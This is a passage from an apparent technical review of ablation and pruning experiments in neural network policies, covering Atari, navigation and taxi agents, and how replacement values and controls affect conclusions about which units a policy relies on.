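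### Removing every active unit at once

Norton's main test silences all the active units in a layer at once. In Pong, this always lowered the score to −21, the worst possible, whether the policy had one active unit or 64. Norton concludes that the active units carry all the information the policy needs for the task.

The result was almost certain in advance. The inactive units output close to zero by definition, so silencing the active ones leaves the next layer with practically no input. Counting only the trained layers,

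$$h_1 \approx 0, \qquad h_2 \approx \mathrm{relu}(b_2), \qquad N \approx W_3\, \mathrm{relu}(b_2) + b_3 .$$

If a policy's only link to the screen is cut, its action scores become constants and it presses the same button in every frame. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test for learning agents, gives a score of −21.0 in Pong for an agent that always takes the same action. The cut policy will score that badly no matter how it used its hidden units.

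Norton also silenced the active units at different stages of training and reports that the score was already −21 after five million steps, long before the policies played well. Norton infers that the policies depended on these units from early on. But two of the three intact policies also scored −21.00 at that point, so silencing the units could not have lowered their scores, and the test cannot show whether those two policies depended on them.

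The intact score alone is enough to show that a good Pong policy uses the screen. If pressing the same button throughout never scores better than −21, a policy without memory that scores +19 must be responding to something on the screen, and in this network all such information passes through the first trained layer. Silencing one unit at a time, or half of the active units, could show how the work is divided among them.

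Norton's reverse test, which silences the inactive units and keeps the active ones, is a little more informative. The scores barely changed. In one policy with three active units, the score went from +15.2 to +14.8. Much of this result also follows from the definition of inactive, because silencing a unit that is always near zero has almost no effect. But a unit that stays silent for 999 frames and then reaches an activation of 5 also counts as inactive, because its average is only 0.005. The test shows that if the policy has such units, it can do without them.

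The game of Freeway shows most clearly how little the removal of all active units proves. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. A collision pushes the chicken back but doesn't end the episode, so an agent that simply holds "up" scores about 22, roughly 65% of the best possible score. Norton reports these results for three policies:

| Freeway policy | Active units in first trained layer | Intact | Active units silenced in first trained layer | Active units silenced in second trained layer |
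|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters, seed 1 | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Random filters, seed 4 | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| Trained filters, seed 7 | 57 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 0.0 |

Seed 1 scores about the same with and without its active units because it always presses up, and its biases are enough to make it do so. Norton rightly calls these units vestigial and warns that counting active units doesn't show whether a policy needs them.

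For seed 4, the fall from 20.8 to 0.0 is doubtful evidence that the active units do useful work, although Norton takes it as proof. Silencing either layer cuts the policy off from the screen, so it presses one button throughout. The score falls to 0.0 when the first layer is silenced but rises to 22.4 when the second is (last column). The remaining biases determine the button, which is evidently "up" with the second layer silenced and one that never gets the chicken across with the first silenced. The difference between 0.0 and 22.4 therefore comes from the biases. In seed 7, the same thing happens with the layers reversed.

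Seed 4's intact score of 20.8 is no better than holding "up", so it doesn't suggest that the policy responds to traffic either. Its active units may only push it constantly towards that button. Recording its actions would show whether it ever presses anything else. If it does, holding its active units at their averages would show whether those choices improve the score. If the score stayed near 21, the policy would be gaining nothing from its view of the road. Ten agents that Norton trained with a different implementation and ordinary trained filters scored between 33.3 and 33.8. Holding a single button can't produce such scores, so these agents must be using their visual input.

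## What happens when the removed units are known to carry a particular feature?

Norton chose units because they were active, and Meyes and colleagues chose blocks by their position in a layer. Neither knew beforehand what the units carried. An experimenter who first finds the units that carry a particular feature, such as the location of a target, can test more specifically whether the policy still finds the target without them. The test is only as good as the match between the units and the feature, and in several experiments that match was looser than the units' names suggest.

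### How to match a unit to a feature

A unit's incoming weights are the most direct evidence of what it carries. In the hand-built fuel detector, both units have a weight only from the fuel input, so they can carry only fuel. Units in trained networks usually draw on more than one input, although training can make the wiring simpler. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, placed the neurons of small policy networks on a plane and penalised connections during training, especially long ones. Most weights shrank to almost nothing, and the remaining connections were simple enough to read from a diagram. In their Pong policy, strong connections ran from the position of the opponent's paddle.

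A unit's incoming weights show what can reach it. But a strong connection from a feature that hardly varies carries little information, and beyond the first hidden layer the experimenter has to trace every path through ReLU units that switch on and off depending on the input. A strong connection also doesn't prove that the policy needs the feature. Soligo and colleagues trained new Pong policies without the opponent's position, and they played almost as well. However, retraining doesn't show whether the original policy could have coped with the loss.

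Correlation works in any layer. The experimenter records a unit's activation in many situations and checks whether it rises and falls with the feature. The search for grid-like units, which matters for some of the navigation experiments, is an elaborate version of this. In mammals, grid cells are neurons that become active at regularly spaced places, which form a pattern of triangles across the floor. To find similar units in a network, the experimenter maps a unit's average activation at each place, correlates the map with shifted copies of itself, and rotates the resulting pattern. If $r_\theta$ is the correlation between this pattern and a copy turned by $\theta$ degrees, then

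$$\text{grid score} = \min(r_{60}, r_{120}) - \max(r_{30}, r_{90}, r_{150}) .$$

A triangular grid looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees but different after one of 30, so it gets a high score.

Correlation can't separate features that vary together, a weakness that the co-activation ranking of the taxi's neurons had too.

A *probe* is a separate model that learns to predict a feature from the activations of many units at once, so it can find information that no single unit shows clearly. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, used decision trees as probes and then divided the credit for each prediction among the units with a method called SHAP. Let $f(P)$ be the probe's expected prediction when it knows only the activations of the units in set $P$. The credit for unit $i$ among $M$ units is

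$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \bigl[ f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R) \bigr] ,$$

where $R$ runs over all orders in which the units could be revealed, and $P_i^R$ contains the units that come before $i$ in that order. A unit gets a lot of credit if learning its activation usually changes the prediction a lot.

A probe can detect information in a policy's hidden units even if the policy doesn't use it. Dwivedi and colleagues used the hidden units of networks that had never trained on the task to predict which nearby spots an agent could reach. The networks' inputs contained this information, and their random weights preserved enough of it for the predictions to work.

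Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two units carry identical copies of the target's distance and the trees use only one of them, SHAP can give that unit all the credit and the other none. Removing the credited unit may then have no effect, because the policy still has the other copy.

Dwivedi and colleagues trained their probes on routes that a person had steered, with deliberate collisions and detours, because capable agents rarely make such mistakes. This gave the probes more varied examples, but a unit may behave differently on those routes than when the policy is in control.

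The remaining method is to look for the images that excite a unit most. Dai and colleagues' filter with the almost black preferred image has already shown one way this fails. It can also fail because the strongest examples cover only the top of a unit's range. A unit whose ten most exciting frames all show a buzzsaw may also respond to ordinary platforms, more weakly but far more often, and the policy may depend mostly on that weaker response.

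### Finding an object in a room

Dwivedi and colleagues used their probes to choose which units to remove. One of their agents had to find a named object, such as a bowl, in simulated rooms, and succeeded if it got within a metre of the object with it in view. A fixed network trained on photographs processed the camera image and passed its output to a memory layer of 512 units. Reinforcement learning trained this layer together with the choice of action.

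The intact agent succeeded in 45.8% of episodes. Dwivedi and colleagues also measured the efficiency of its routes with a score called success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \, \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)} .$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's route. The agent's SPL was 0.23, about half its success rate, so its successful routes were far from direct.

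The experimenters removed units by holding each one at its average activation, which preserves any constant offset. They compared three groups: units that helped the probe predict whether the target was visible, units that helped it predict whether the spot ahead was reachable, and randomly chosen units.

Holding ten of the target units at their averages caused a large drop in SPL, while doing the same to fifty random units made no significant difference to any measure. The success rate began to fall only when the experimenters removed more target units. With a few of these units missing, the agent apparently wandered for longer but still came across the object, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the early damage.

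Removing reachability units lowered SPL by less and raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent explored more. That would make sense because the agent fails more than half the time, and giving up direct but mistaken routes may lead it to search more of the room. The units' match with reachability was also weak. The probe scored a reachable spot higher than a blocked one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the "reachability units" may have been carrying something else.

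### The wrong name for six units

A second agent shows how a removal can reveal a mistaken match. It had to reach a given point, and a sensor gave it the distance and direction to that point at every step. Reinforcement learning trained the whole network, including the part that processed images, and the agent succeeded in 87.8% of episodes.

Dwivedi and colleagues found that removing 50 random units or 50 reachability units had almost no effect. But when they removed the 50 units that best predicted the agent's distance from its starting point, the success rate dropped almost to zero and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Taken at face value, this would mean that the agent needs information about its distance from the starting point to complete the task.

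Dwivedi and colleagues then found that six of the 50 units were also among the 50 best predictors of the distance to the *target*. Removing only these six again caused a drastic drop. They conclude that the agent failed because it had lost track of the target.

The removal method supports this explanation. Many of the units that ranked highest for distance from the start had almost constant activations, so holding them at their averages changed almost nothing and can't have caused the failure. Removing the other 44 units and leaving the six alone would test this. If the agent still reached its targets, the original label would have been wrong for every unit that mattered to the task.

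An overlap of six units is close to what chance would produce, since two unrelated groups of 50 among 512 units share $50 \times 50 / 512 \approx 4.9$ units on average. A random group of 50 should therefore also contain about five of the top 50 predictors of target distance, yet removing random units did no harm. Most of those 50 predictors are evidently dispensable, and the six must include a few that aren't.

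Dwivedi and colleagues describe the agent's representation of the target as concentrated in about five units, which makes removing random units a weaker control than it seems. If only five of 512 units matter, a random set of 50 misses all of them about 60% of the time, so one harmless random removal is weak evidence for the redundancy that Dwivedi and colleagues infer from it. Repeating the removal with many random sets would show whether some of them stop the agent from reaching its target.

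### A remembered goal

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents*, tested whether grid-like units help an agent return to a place it has visited. In each 90-second episode, the agent searched a square arena for an unmarked goal. Each arrival earned ten points and moved the agent to a random place, from which it had to find its way back.

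The agent had two main parts. One network tracked the agent's position, and many of the 256 units in its output layer were grid-like. Banino and colleagues trained this network by supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers. They trained a second network, which chose the actions, by reinforcement learning, and the two networks shared no training signal. The second network received the 256 activations for the current position and the goal code, a stored copy of the activations from the last visit to the goal.

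The experimenters silenced units only in the goal code, so the agent still had full information about its own position. For the second network, this is the same operation as feature pruning, because the silenced units are its inputs. In one condition, they set to zero the quarter of the goal code with the highest grid scores. In one control condition they silenced a random quarter, and in the other they silenced 64 units that were active in several patches of the arena without forming a grid. They ran 100 episodes for each condition.

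| Agent and goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most grid-like quarter silenced | 126.1 |
| Random quarter silenced | 152.5 |
| 64 patchy units silenced | 151.7 |
| Different agents, trained without any goal code | 123.2 |
| Ordinary agent with its full goal code | 289 |

Each arrival at the goal earned ten points, so the drop in score from silencing the grid-like units amounts to two or three fewer visits per episode than in the controls. Banino and colleagues call the effect relatively mild and attribute its mildness to the agent's training, during which a changing random mask silenced a fifth of the goal code. They added the mask because they expected the agent to fail completely without it.

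The last two rows suggest a different reading, though they come from agents that trained differently. Even the random removal left the agent far below the ordinary score of 289. Without the grid-like units, it did hardly better than agents that never had a goal code. If the scores are comparable, the goal code still added about 29 points after the random removal, and removing the grid-like units instead eliminated about 26 of those points. Banino and colleagues don't give the same agent's score with its goal code intact, so we can't tell how much each removal lowered the score.

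Two details of the design bias the comparison towards a larger effect from removing grid-like units. The agent was trained with random gaps in the goal code, and the random control resembles those gaps more closely than the targeted removal does. The controls also spared units that signal the direction the agent is facing, which Banino and colleagues consider crucial. The grid condition did not deliberately spare these units, and in an earlier version of the position network 11% of the grid-like units also responded to direction. If the proportion was similar here, about seven of the 64 silenced units also signalled direction.

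The result is also less certain than the manuscript suggests. It gives the difference between the grid-like and random removals as 0.38 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.42. The formula it states, for two groups of $n$ episodes and an effect of size $d$, gives

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} + \frac{d^2}{4n}} = 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{2}{100} + \frac{0.38^2}{400}} \approx 0.28 ,$$

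so the interval should run from about 0.10 to 0.66. The narrower interval is what one gets by leaving out the first term. The effect still appears to be real, but it could be small.

Finally, the goal code is all zeros until the agent first reaches the goal in an episode. Silencing a quarter of the code may therefore push the policy towards searching again, as if it hadn't found the goal yet. Replacing the silenced values with those from a random place would remove the same information without making the code look more like it does before the goal is found.

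### Two groups of units, each a control for the other

Researchers can also use a second group of units as a control, instead of random units. If removing group A damages one skill and removing group B damages another, general damage to the network can't easily explain the result. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

*Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on 20 agents trained with reinforcement learning to navigate unfamiliar grids. On each step, an agent could choose a direction, such as up, or choose a neighbouring square by the object shown on it. In some trials only one kind of action was available. In each agent, the researchers picked ten "vector" units, whose activations best predicted the scores of the direction actions, and ten "transition" units, whose activations best predicted the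 scores of the object actions. Ten "unspecialized" units that predicted neither served as an extra control. One figure caption gives the group size as 20, but the statistics cover 600 units, which matches three groups of ten in each of 20 agents.

In direction-only trials, agents took more extra steps without the vector units than without the transition units, and the reverse was true in object-only trials. When both kinds of action were available, agents without vector units chose directions less often, and agents without transition units chose objects less often. The experiment measured outcomes as extra steps to the goal, so it doesn't show how often a damaged agent would have failed to reach it.

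The researchers matched these units to actions instead of features. Part of the result is therefore unsurprising, because removing the units that best predict the direction scores is likely to disturb those scores. The researchers checked what the units carried only afterwards. The positions of the agent and the goal were easiest to read from the vector units, while the transition units were better at indicating whether a landmark or the goal was next to the agent. Agents may navigate badly by direction without the vector units because they lose information about their position, but those units may also act directly on the direction scores. Removing the units can't separate the two explanations, and the unspecialized units don't help because the researchers chose them for having the least to do with the actions.

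AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021), in *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*, looked for a similar split in agents with a long-term memory. In their task, two objects appear and only one gives a reward. The agent must turn to a cross in the middle and then choose an object, six times with the same pair. When a pair returns in a later episode, a cue lets the agent retrieve what it stored earlier. The researchers trained 50 agents with reinforcement learning and analysed the best 30.

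The match between unit and feature came from the network's own wiring. Each of the 256 memory units has a gate that controls how much of its stored value returns:

$$c_t = i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} + r_t \odot \tanh(m_t) .$$

Here $c_t$ holds the current activations of the memory units, $\tilde c_t$ is new information, and $m_t$ is what the agent retrieved from long-term memory. The gates $i_t$, $f_t$ and $r_t$ have values between 0 and 1. After training, about a quarter of the units kept their retrieval gate $r_t$ at 0.9 or higher. AlKhamissi and colleagues call units with open retrieval gates "episodic", because they bring back facts about a particular pair, and call units with closed retrieval gates "abstract".

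They set the two groups to zero separately. Without the episodic units whose gates were at least 0.9 open, the agents' performance on the first choice with a familiar pair fell by 30%, while the time they took to turn to the cross barely changed. Removing abstract units made the agents slower to find the cross and gradually worsened their first choice. So the episodic units seem to matter mainly for remembering the right object, while the abstract units matter for both remembering it and finding the cross.

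An agent that guesses picks the right object half the time. If the intact agents were almost always right and the fall is in percentage points, removing the units eliminated about three-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

The experiment did not include a control that zeroed random units, and the groups differed in size. At the 0.9 threshold, "episodic" covers about 64 units and "abstract" the other 192. The result is more convincing because zeroing the smaller group did so much damage to the first choice. However, zeroing an episodic unit erases its current activation as well as the retrieved value. Setting only the corresponding entries of $m_t$ to zero would show whether the agents had lost their memory of earlier episodes or their ability to retain any information. This test would also need some care, because the network receives zeros for $m_t$ when a pair is new.

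### Modules that control one direction each

Soligo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks with penalised connections on small grid games, and groups of neurons in these networks separated from one another. In one game, the agent had to reach a goal in a three-dimensional grid without hitting moving obstacles. In another, it had to go to the correct one of two keys. An algorithm that looks for tightly connected groups found modules that each handled movement along one axis. A module typically received the coordinates for its axis and led to the two actions for moving along it.

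The experimenters tried two interventions on each module. They either set all its parameters to −50, which was meant to switch it off, or reversed the sign of every parameter. They then ran 10,000 episodes. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so they report the average return as the success rate:

| Network | Module's axis | Intact | Set to −50 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
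| 3D obstacles | forward/backward | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 3D obstacles | left/right | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 3D obstacles | up/down | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Keys, strong penalty | up/down | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Keys, strong penalty | left/right | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Keys, weak penalty | up/down | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Keys, weak penalty | left/right | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

In the first two networks, switching off a module mostly stopped the agent from moving along the matching axis. For example, forward and backward moves dropped from 36% to 6% of actions. This is good evidence that each module controls movement along its axis, as Soligo and colleagues think.

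Switching off a module is weaker evidence about features, because each module contains both the coordinates for an axis and the actions that use them. An agent that could see the key perfectly but not move up or down would also fail often. On the four-by-four grid of the key game, an agent and key that start in different random squares share a row 3 times in 15, so an agent confined to its row would succeed in about 20% of episodes. The agent with its up/down module switched off succeeded in 35%, and it still made the occasional vertical move. To test the loss of a feature by itself, the experimenter would have to remove only the coordinates from the module.

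Soligo and colleagues observe that switching off a module in the obstacle games doesn't raise the share of actions that end in failure. They take this as a sign that the remaining modules still make sound decisions. Per episode, the picture is different. If each action ends the episode successfully with probability $S$ and unsuccessfully with probability $F$, and these rates are roughly constant, then

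$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{S}{S + F} .$$

Averaged over all actions, $S$ was 29.1% and $F$ was 8.9% in the intact obstacle network, so $S/(S+F)$ was 0.77. With the forward/backward module switched off, $S$ fell to 1.6% and $F$ to 2.4%, which lowered the ratio to 0.40. The share of episodes that ended in failure therefore rose from 23% to 60%. The failure rate per action fell because the agent took about 25 actions per episode instead of two or three, and most of them achieved nothing.

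The last two rows of the table show a possible problem with the method. Reversing a module's signs should do more harm than switching it off by setting its parameters to −50, since reversal makes the agent move the wrong way. It did in the first two networks, but in the network with the weak penalty, switching modules off did more harm. The effect was most extreme for the left/right module, where left and right moves fell by less than half but success fell to 0.16. This network's modules still shared many connections, so the large negative weights probably disrupted other decisions too. Soligo and colleagues expect that changing activations instead of parameters will work better in networks whose modules are less separated.

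These policies are also unusual because the penalty had removed around 90% or more of their parameters by the time modules appeared. It lowered the success rate by about 12% in the obstacle games and by less than 1% in the key game. Training without the penalty does not push a policy to separate its axes so neatly.

### Blinding an agent to one hazard

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) studies an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels where the agent must get past hazards to reach a coin. The researchers worked out which features the agent's vision network detects, then edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to certain hazards while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. They recorded which hazards made the edited agents fail. An overall success rate can't distinguish an agent that no longer detects buzzsaws from one that plays worse in general.

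Here each hazard is a control for the others. If an agent blinded to buzzsaws dies at buzzsaws more often but handles moving enemies as well as before, the edited weights must have carried something specific to buzzsaws. The taxi's failures could be divided in the same way, into running out of fuel, never finding the passenger and driving to the wrong destination, and each removal should mainly increase one of them.

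The comparison should count failures per encounter, because an agent that dies early meets fewer of the later hazards. Suppose enemies kill 2% of the agents that reach them, and all agents reach them. If an edit makes 10% of agents die at a buzzsaw beforehand, deaths by enemy fall to 1.8% of episodes. The agent would seem slightly better at avoiding enemies, although its response to them had not changed.

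### Do selective units matter more?

A unit that responds to one thing and ignores everything else looks important, and researchers tend to pick such units for their experiments. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested this assumption in image classifiers. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation for the class of images that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes, then

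$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} .$$

The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds to all classes equally. It was a poor predictor of how much removing the unit reduced the classifier's performance.

A unit can be highly selective but unimportant, or the reverse, because selectivity depends on what drives the unit and importance depends on how later layers use its output. In the taxi task, suppose a unit in the last hidden layer outputs 1 when a passenger is on board and 0 otherwise. If we treat these two situations as we would image classes, its selectivity is 1. But if it has the same weight to every action, removing it never changes the taxi's choice. Suppose another unit outputs 5.5 with a passenger and 4.5 without, so its selectivity is only 0.1. If its weights to two actions differ by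 1, setting it to zero shifts the gap between their scores by about 5, which could change many decisions.

The second unit would look much less important if the experimenter held it at its average of 5, because the gap would shift by only 0.5. Zeroing can therefore exaggerate the importance of units that are always active, which tend to have low selectivity. A fair comparison between selective and unselective units should include removals that hold each unit at its average.

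In navigation policies, the effect of removing such units seems to depend on the task. *Navigation task and action space* (2022) describes agents that learned by reinforcement learning to return to an unmarked goal and to head for a visible cue. In the first task, many units became place-like, active in one part of the arena whichever way the agent faced. In the second, many responded to the cue's distance and direction. The researchers added random noise to units instead of silencing them, and measured the proportion of successful trials.

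Noise in place-like units did the most harm in the unmarked-goal task, whether it affected one unit or all of them. In the cue task, noise in a single unit of any type was catastrophic, and the units that tracked the cue were no more critical than the rest. Noise is harsher than removal because strong noise can push a unit far outside its normal range and disrupt the policy through its outgoing weights, even if the unit normally carries nothing useful. The cue task results may therefore reflect the network's sensitivity to interference more than its need for each unit's information.

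Although the policy with place-like units depended on them, the same researchers found that an agent can learn the unmarked-goal task without them. When they restricted agents to turning and moving relative to their own viewpoint, no such units appeared, but the agents learned about as quickly and ended up only slightly worse. These agents coped less well with new starting points, especially in large arenas.

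Grid-like units provide the most direct test of whether a striking response pattern makes a unit important, although the network tested was not a policy. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning to train a network of 4,096 recurrent units to estimate position from movement. They then pruned increasing numbers of units and measured the error in the estimated position. Removing the units with the highest grid scores increased the error about as much as removing random units.

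Another group of units, which Schøyen and colleagues had found by clustering, mattered far more. The joint activity of these 604 units traced out the surface of a torus, or doughnut, as the position changed. Most of them were active in parallel stripes, and few had high grid scores. Only 56 were among the 604 most grid-like units, compared with about 89 expected by chance. Removing 200 units from this group broke down the torus and left the network hardly able to track its position. The torus persisted when 200 random units were removed, about 30 of which would have come from this group.

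Grid-like units mattered to Banino's agent but not to this network, which may be because the two studies removed them from different places. Schøyen and colleagues removed them from the network that calculates the position, while Banino and colleagues removed them from the stored goal code and left that calculation intact. A policy could rely on grid-like units to compare its position with a remembered goal even if they are of little use for keeping track of that position.

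## What does a fall in task completion prove?

Suppose cutting the fuel input lowers a taxi policy's completion probability from 1 to 0. The experimenter changed only one thing, so that change caused the fall. This shows only that the policy could not reach its original success rate in this environment when a zero replaced the true fuel value. Papers often make broader claims, each of which needs more evidence: that the policy relies on the feature, that the feature matters more than others, or that a unit exists to do a particular job.

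*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats 26 methods of explaining a model as variations on removing features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour they measure and how they summarise the feature's influence. The paper traces the reasoning to Mill's method of difference, which attributes a change in outcome to the only circumstance that differs. In feature pruning, the only difference is whether the network receives the true fuel level or a zero.

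Comparing task completion before and after pruning a neuron tests very little about how the network works. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a model with only an input, an output and a two-valued variable is enough to describe an ablation study. The variable can represent whether a part of the network is intact, but not what that part computes.

### Choosing the replacement value

A taxi whose fuel level reads zero may act as if its tank were empty. But an empty tank ends the episode, so the network probably had little or no training in choosing actions with that reading, and the taxi may behave more strangely.

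*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a neuron's value can do harm. *Deletion* removes information that the network was using. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which can make the network treat one situation as another or leave it with a combination of values that never occurred in training. A fall in task completion shows that the network used the neuron's information only if the fall comes from deletion.

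They compare several replacements. Let $A(x)$ be a component's normal value in situation $x$, and let $X'$ be a situation drawn independently of $x$:

| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Applied to the fuel input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | always empty |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | always the average level |
| Resample ablation | $A(X')$ | the level from another moment |
| Optimal ablation | $a^*$ | the constant that disturbs the output least |

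If $M(x)$ is the intact network's output and $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M_a(X), M(X))\bigr],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs differ. No replacement that ignores $x$ can have a lower expected loss. A randomly drawn replacement has an expected loss of $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, which is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any harm beyond $g(a^*)$ must therefore come from spoofing.

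Li and Janson measured the difference in GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task that involved completing sentences with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value.

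The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking they got by replacing a component's values with those from a matched sentence with different names, which keeps most other information intact. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that zero ablation was too aggressive, because more components had to stay in the network to preserve its performance.

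Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), however, chose zero ablation over mean ablation in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* because the results of mean ablation varied much more between their models. This variation is a reason to distrust their mean-ablation results, but consistent results aren't necessarily accurate. For example, a replacement value that reliably disrupts every network will also give consistent results.

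All of these comparisons come from language models and measure changes in output or accuracy. For a policy whose features take a few whole-number values, an experimenter can avoid the choice by trying every constant. The taxi's fuel level runs from 0 to 10, so this takes eleven chains, or about a minute at the speed COOL-MC reached in 2022. The best constant for task completion is

$$v^* = \arg\max_v P_{f_i := v}(\Diamond\, \mathit{goal}),$$

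where $f_i := v$ means that the network always receives $v$ for feature $i$. If the taxi fails with a reading of 0 but always finishes with a reading of 6, it doesn't need to know how much fuel it has. If it fails with every constant, its success depends on the reading changing with the situation, which is what reliance means.

In a task with many steps, the result can depend on how often the experimenter resamples. Suppose the lamp at the fork keeps its value for the whole episode, and the wrong door leads back to the fork instead of into a pit. If the experimenter replaces the lamp's value with any constant, the agent always tries the same door and succeeds in half the episodes. If the experimenter draws a new random value at every visit, the agent tries both doors and eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, as the intact agent does. Li and Janson's guarantee doesn't cover this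 case, because a series of fresh draws isn't an average over constants. Drawing one value per episode brings the success rate back to one half.

Whether pruning seems to help or harm can also depend on the replacement. In the bridge-maintenance study by Gross, a policy looks after three bridges for 20 years, with a budget that refills every four years. One input gives the current year of the budget cycle, from 0 to 3. The study fixed this input at each value in turn and computed the probability that the policy ever uses up its budget:

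| Year of the cycle shown to the policy | Probability of using up the budget |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.00000117 |
| Always 0 | 0.00000014 |
| Always 1 | 0.00000149 |
| Always 2 | 0.00000489 |
| Always 3 | 0.00000042 |

Fixing the year input at 0 has the same effect as pruning it, and lowers the probability of running out of money to about an eighth of its original value. Fixing it at 2 makes the probability about four times as high. An experimenter who tried only 0 would conclude that knowing the year makes the policy more likely to overspend, while one who tried only 2 would conclude that it makes the policy less likely to. Neither change matters in practice, because the policy almost never runs out of money. The probabilities are close to Storm's default precision of $10^{-6}$, so the comparison is reliable only if Storm applied that precision relative to each result's size.

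### Coarsening a feature

A milder test, which Gross calls feature lumping, keeps the feature but makes it less precise. The bridge policy receives a condition rating for each bridge, from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). In the policy's input, Gross replaced the first bridge's ratings of 0 to 3 with 2, 4 to 6 with 5, and 7 to 9 with 7. The probability that any bridge fails within 20 years barely changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542.

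Lumping causes much less spoofing here than pruning would. No reading is off by more than two points, and a bridge in good condition still has a better reading than one in poor condition. Pruning the same input would give the policy the reading for a collapsed bridge. Because a collapse ends the episode, the policy was never trained to act after one.

The result shows that this policy doesn't need exact ratings for the first bridge, but it may still need approximate ones. An experimenter could test this by merging the bins step by step until only one is left. With a single bin, the network always receives the same value, so ablation with a constant is the extreme case of merging bins. The number of bins at which the policy starts to fail is more informative than one test with a constant.

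The same procedure could help explain why the taxi failed its first job without the fuel, destination-x and job-count inputs. If the taxi uses the fuel level only to decide when to refuel, two bins, "low" and "not low", may be enough. If it uses the falling fuel level to track its progress along the route, two bins would erase most of that information. The experimenter should try several boundaries between the bins, because a badly placed one could also disrupt a policy that uses the fuel level only to time refueling.

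### How small changes add up

The size of a fall in task completion doesn't measure how often a policy uses a feature. COOL-MC found 206 states on the taxi's routes to finishing two jobs. If every route passes through the same state, and pruning makes the taxi take a fatal action there, the completion probability falls to 0 even though the action has changed in only 0.5% of the states.

A formula separates how often a changed decision comes up from how much harm it does. Let $\pi$ be the intact policy, $\tilde\pi$ the pruned one, and $D$ the set of states in which they choose different actions. Let $x_s$ be the intact policy's chance of success from state $s$, and $n_s$ the average number of times per episode that the *pruned* policy visits $s$. If the pruned policy's episodes always end, then

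$$P_{\text{intact}} - P_{\text{pruned}} = \sum_{s \in D} n_s\, \ell_s, \qquad \ell_s = x_s - \sum_{s'} Tr(s, \tilde\pi(s), s')\, x_{s'} .$$

The loss $\ell_s$ is how much the chance of success drops if the pruned network chooses one action in $s$ and the intact network makes every decision after that. The formula holds because the losses along an episode add up to the difference between the intact policy's chance of success at the start and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

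In the original lamp example, pruning changes only the decision at the fork when the lamp is at 1. The pruned agent visits that state $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.526$ times per episode on average, and each visit loses a success that was otherwise certain, so $\ell_s = 1$. The fall is therefore 0.526, which matches the drop from 1 to 0.474.

A large fall can also come from a small risk of failure repeated over many steps. A policy with a 1% risk of failure at each step completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ and a ten-step task with probability of about 0.90, so it fails the longer task more than six times as often.

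Studies should report the share of states in which pruning changes the action, as well as the completion probability. COOL-MC already queries the network in every state of the intact policy's chain, so running the pruned network on the same states takes almost no extra compute. Weighting each state by how often the policy visits it would show how many decisions change in a typical episode. If the completion probability falls to 0, one changed action suggests a bottleneck, while changes in 80% of states suggest that the network no longer works properly.

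The losses $\ell_s$ would show which of the changed decisions matter, and Storm can compute them from the environment model. The score gap that Gross and Spieker use to find critical states is less suitable. It depends on the network's own estimates, which may be wrong, and it compares the best action with the worst rather than with the one the pruned network picks.

An early failure also hides what would have happened later. If the taxi runs out of fuel on its first job, the test doesn't show whether it needs the fuel level on its second. Starting the pruned policy from the states just after the first delivery would test that separately.

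### The transistors that stopped one game

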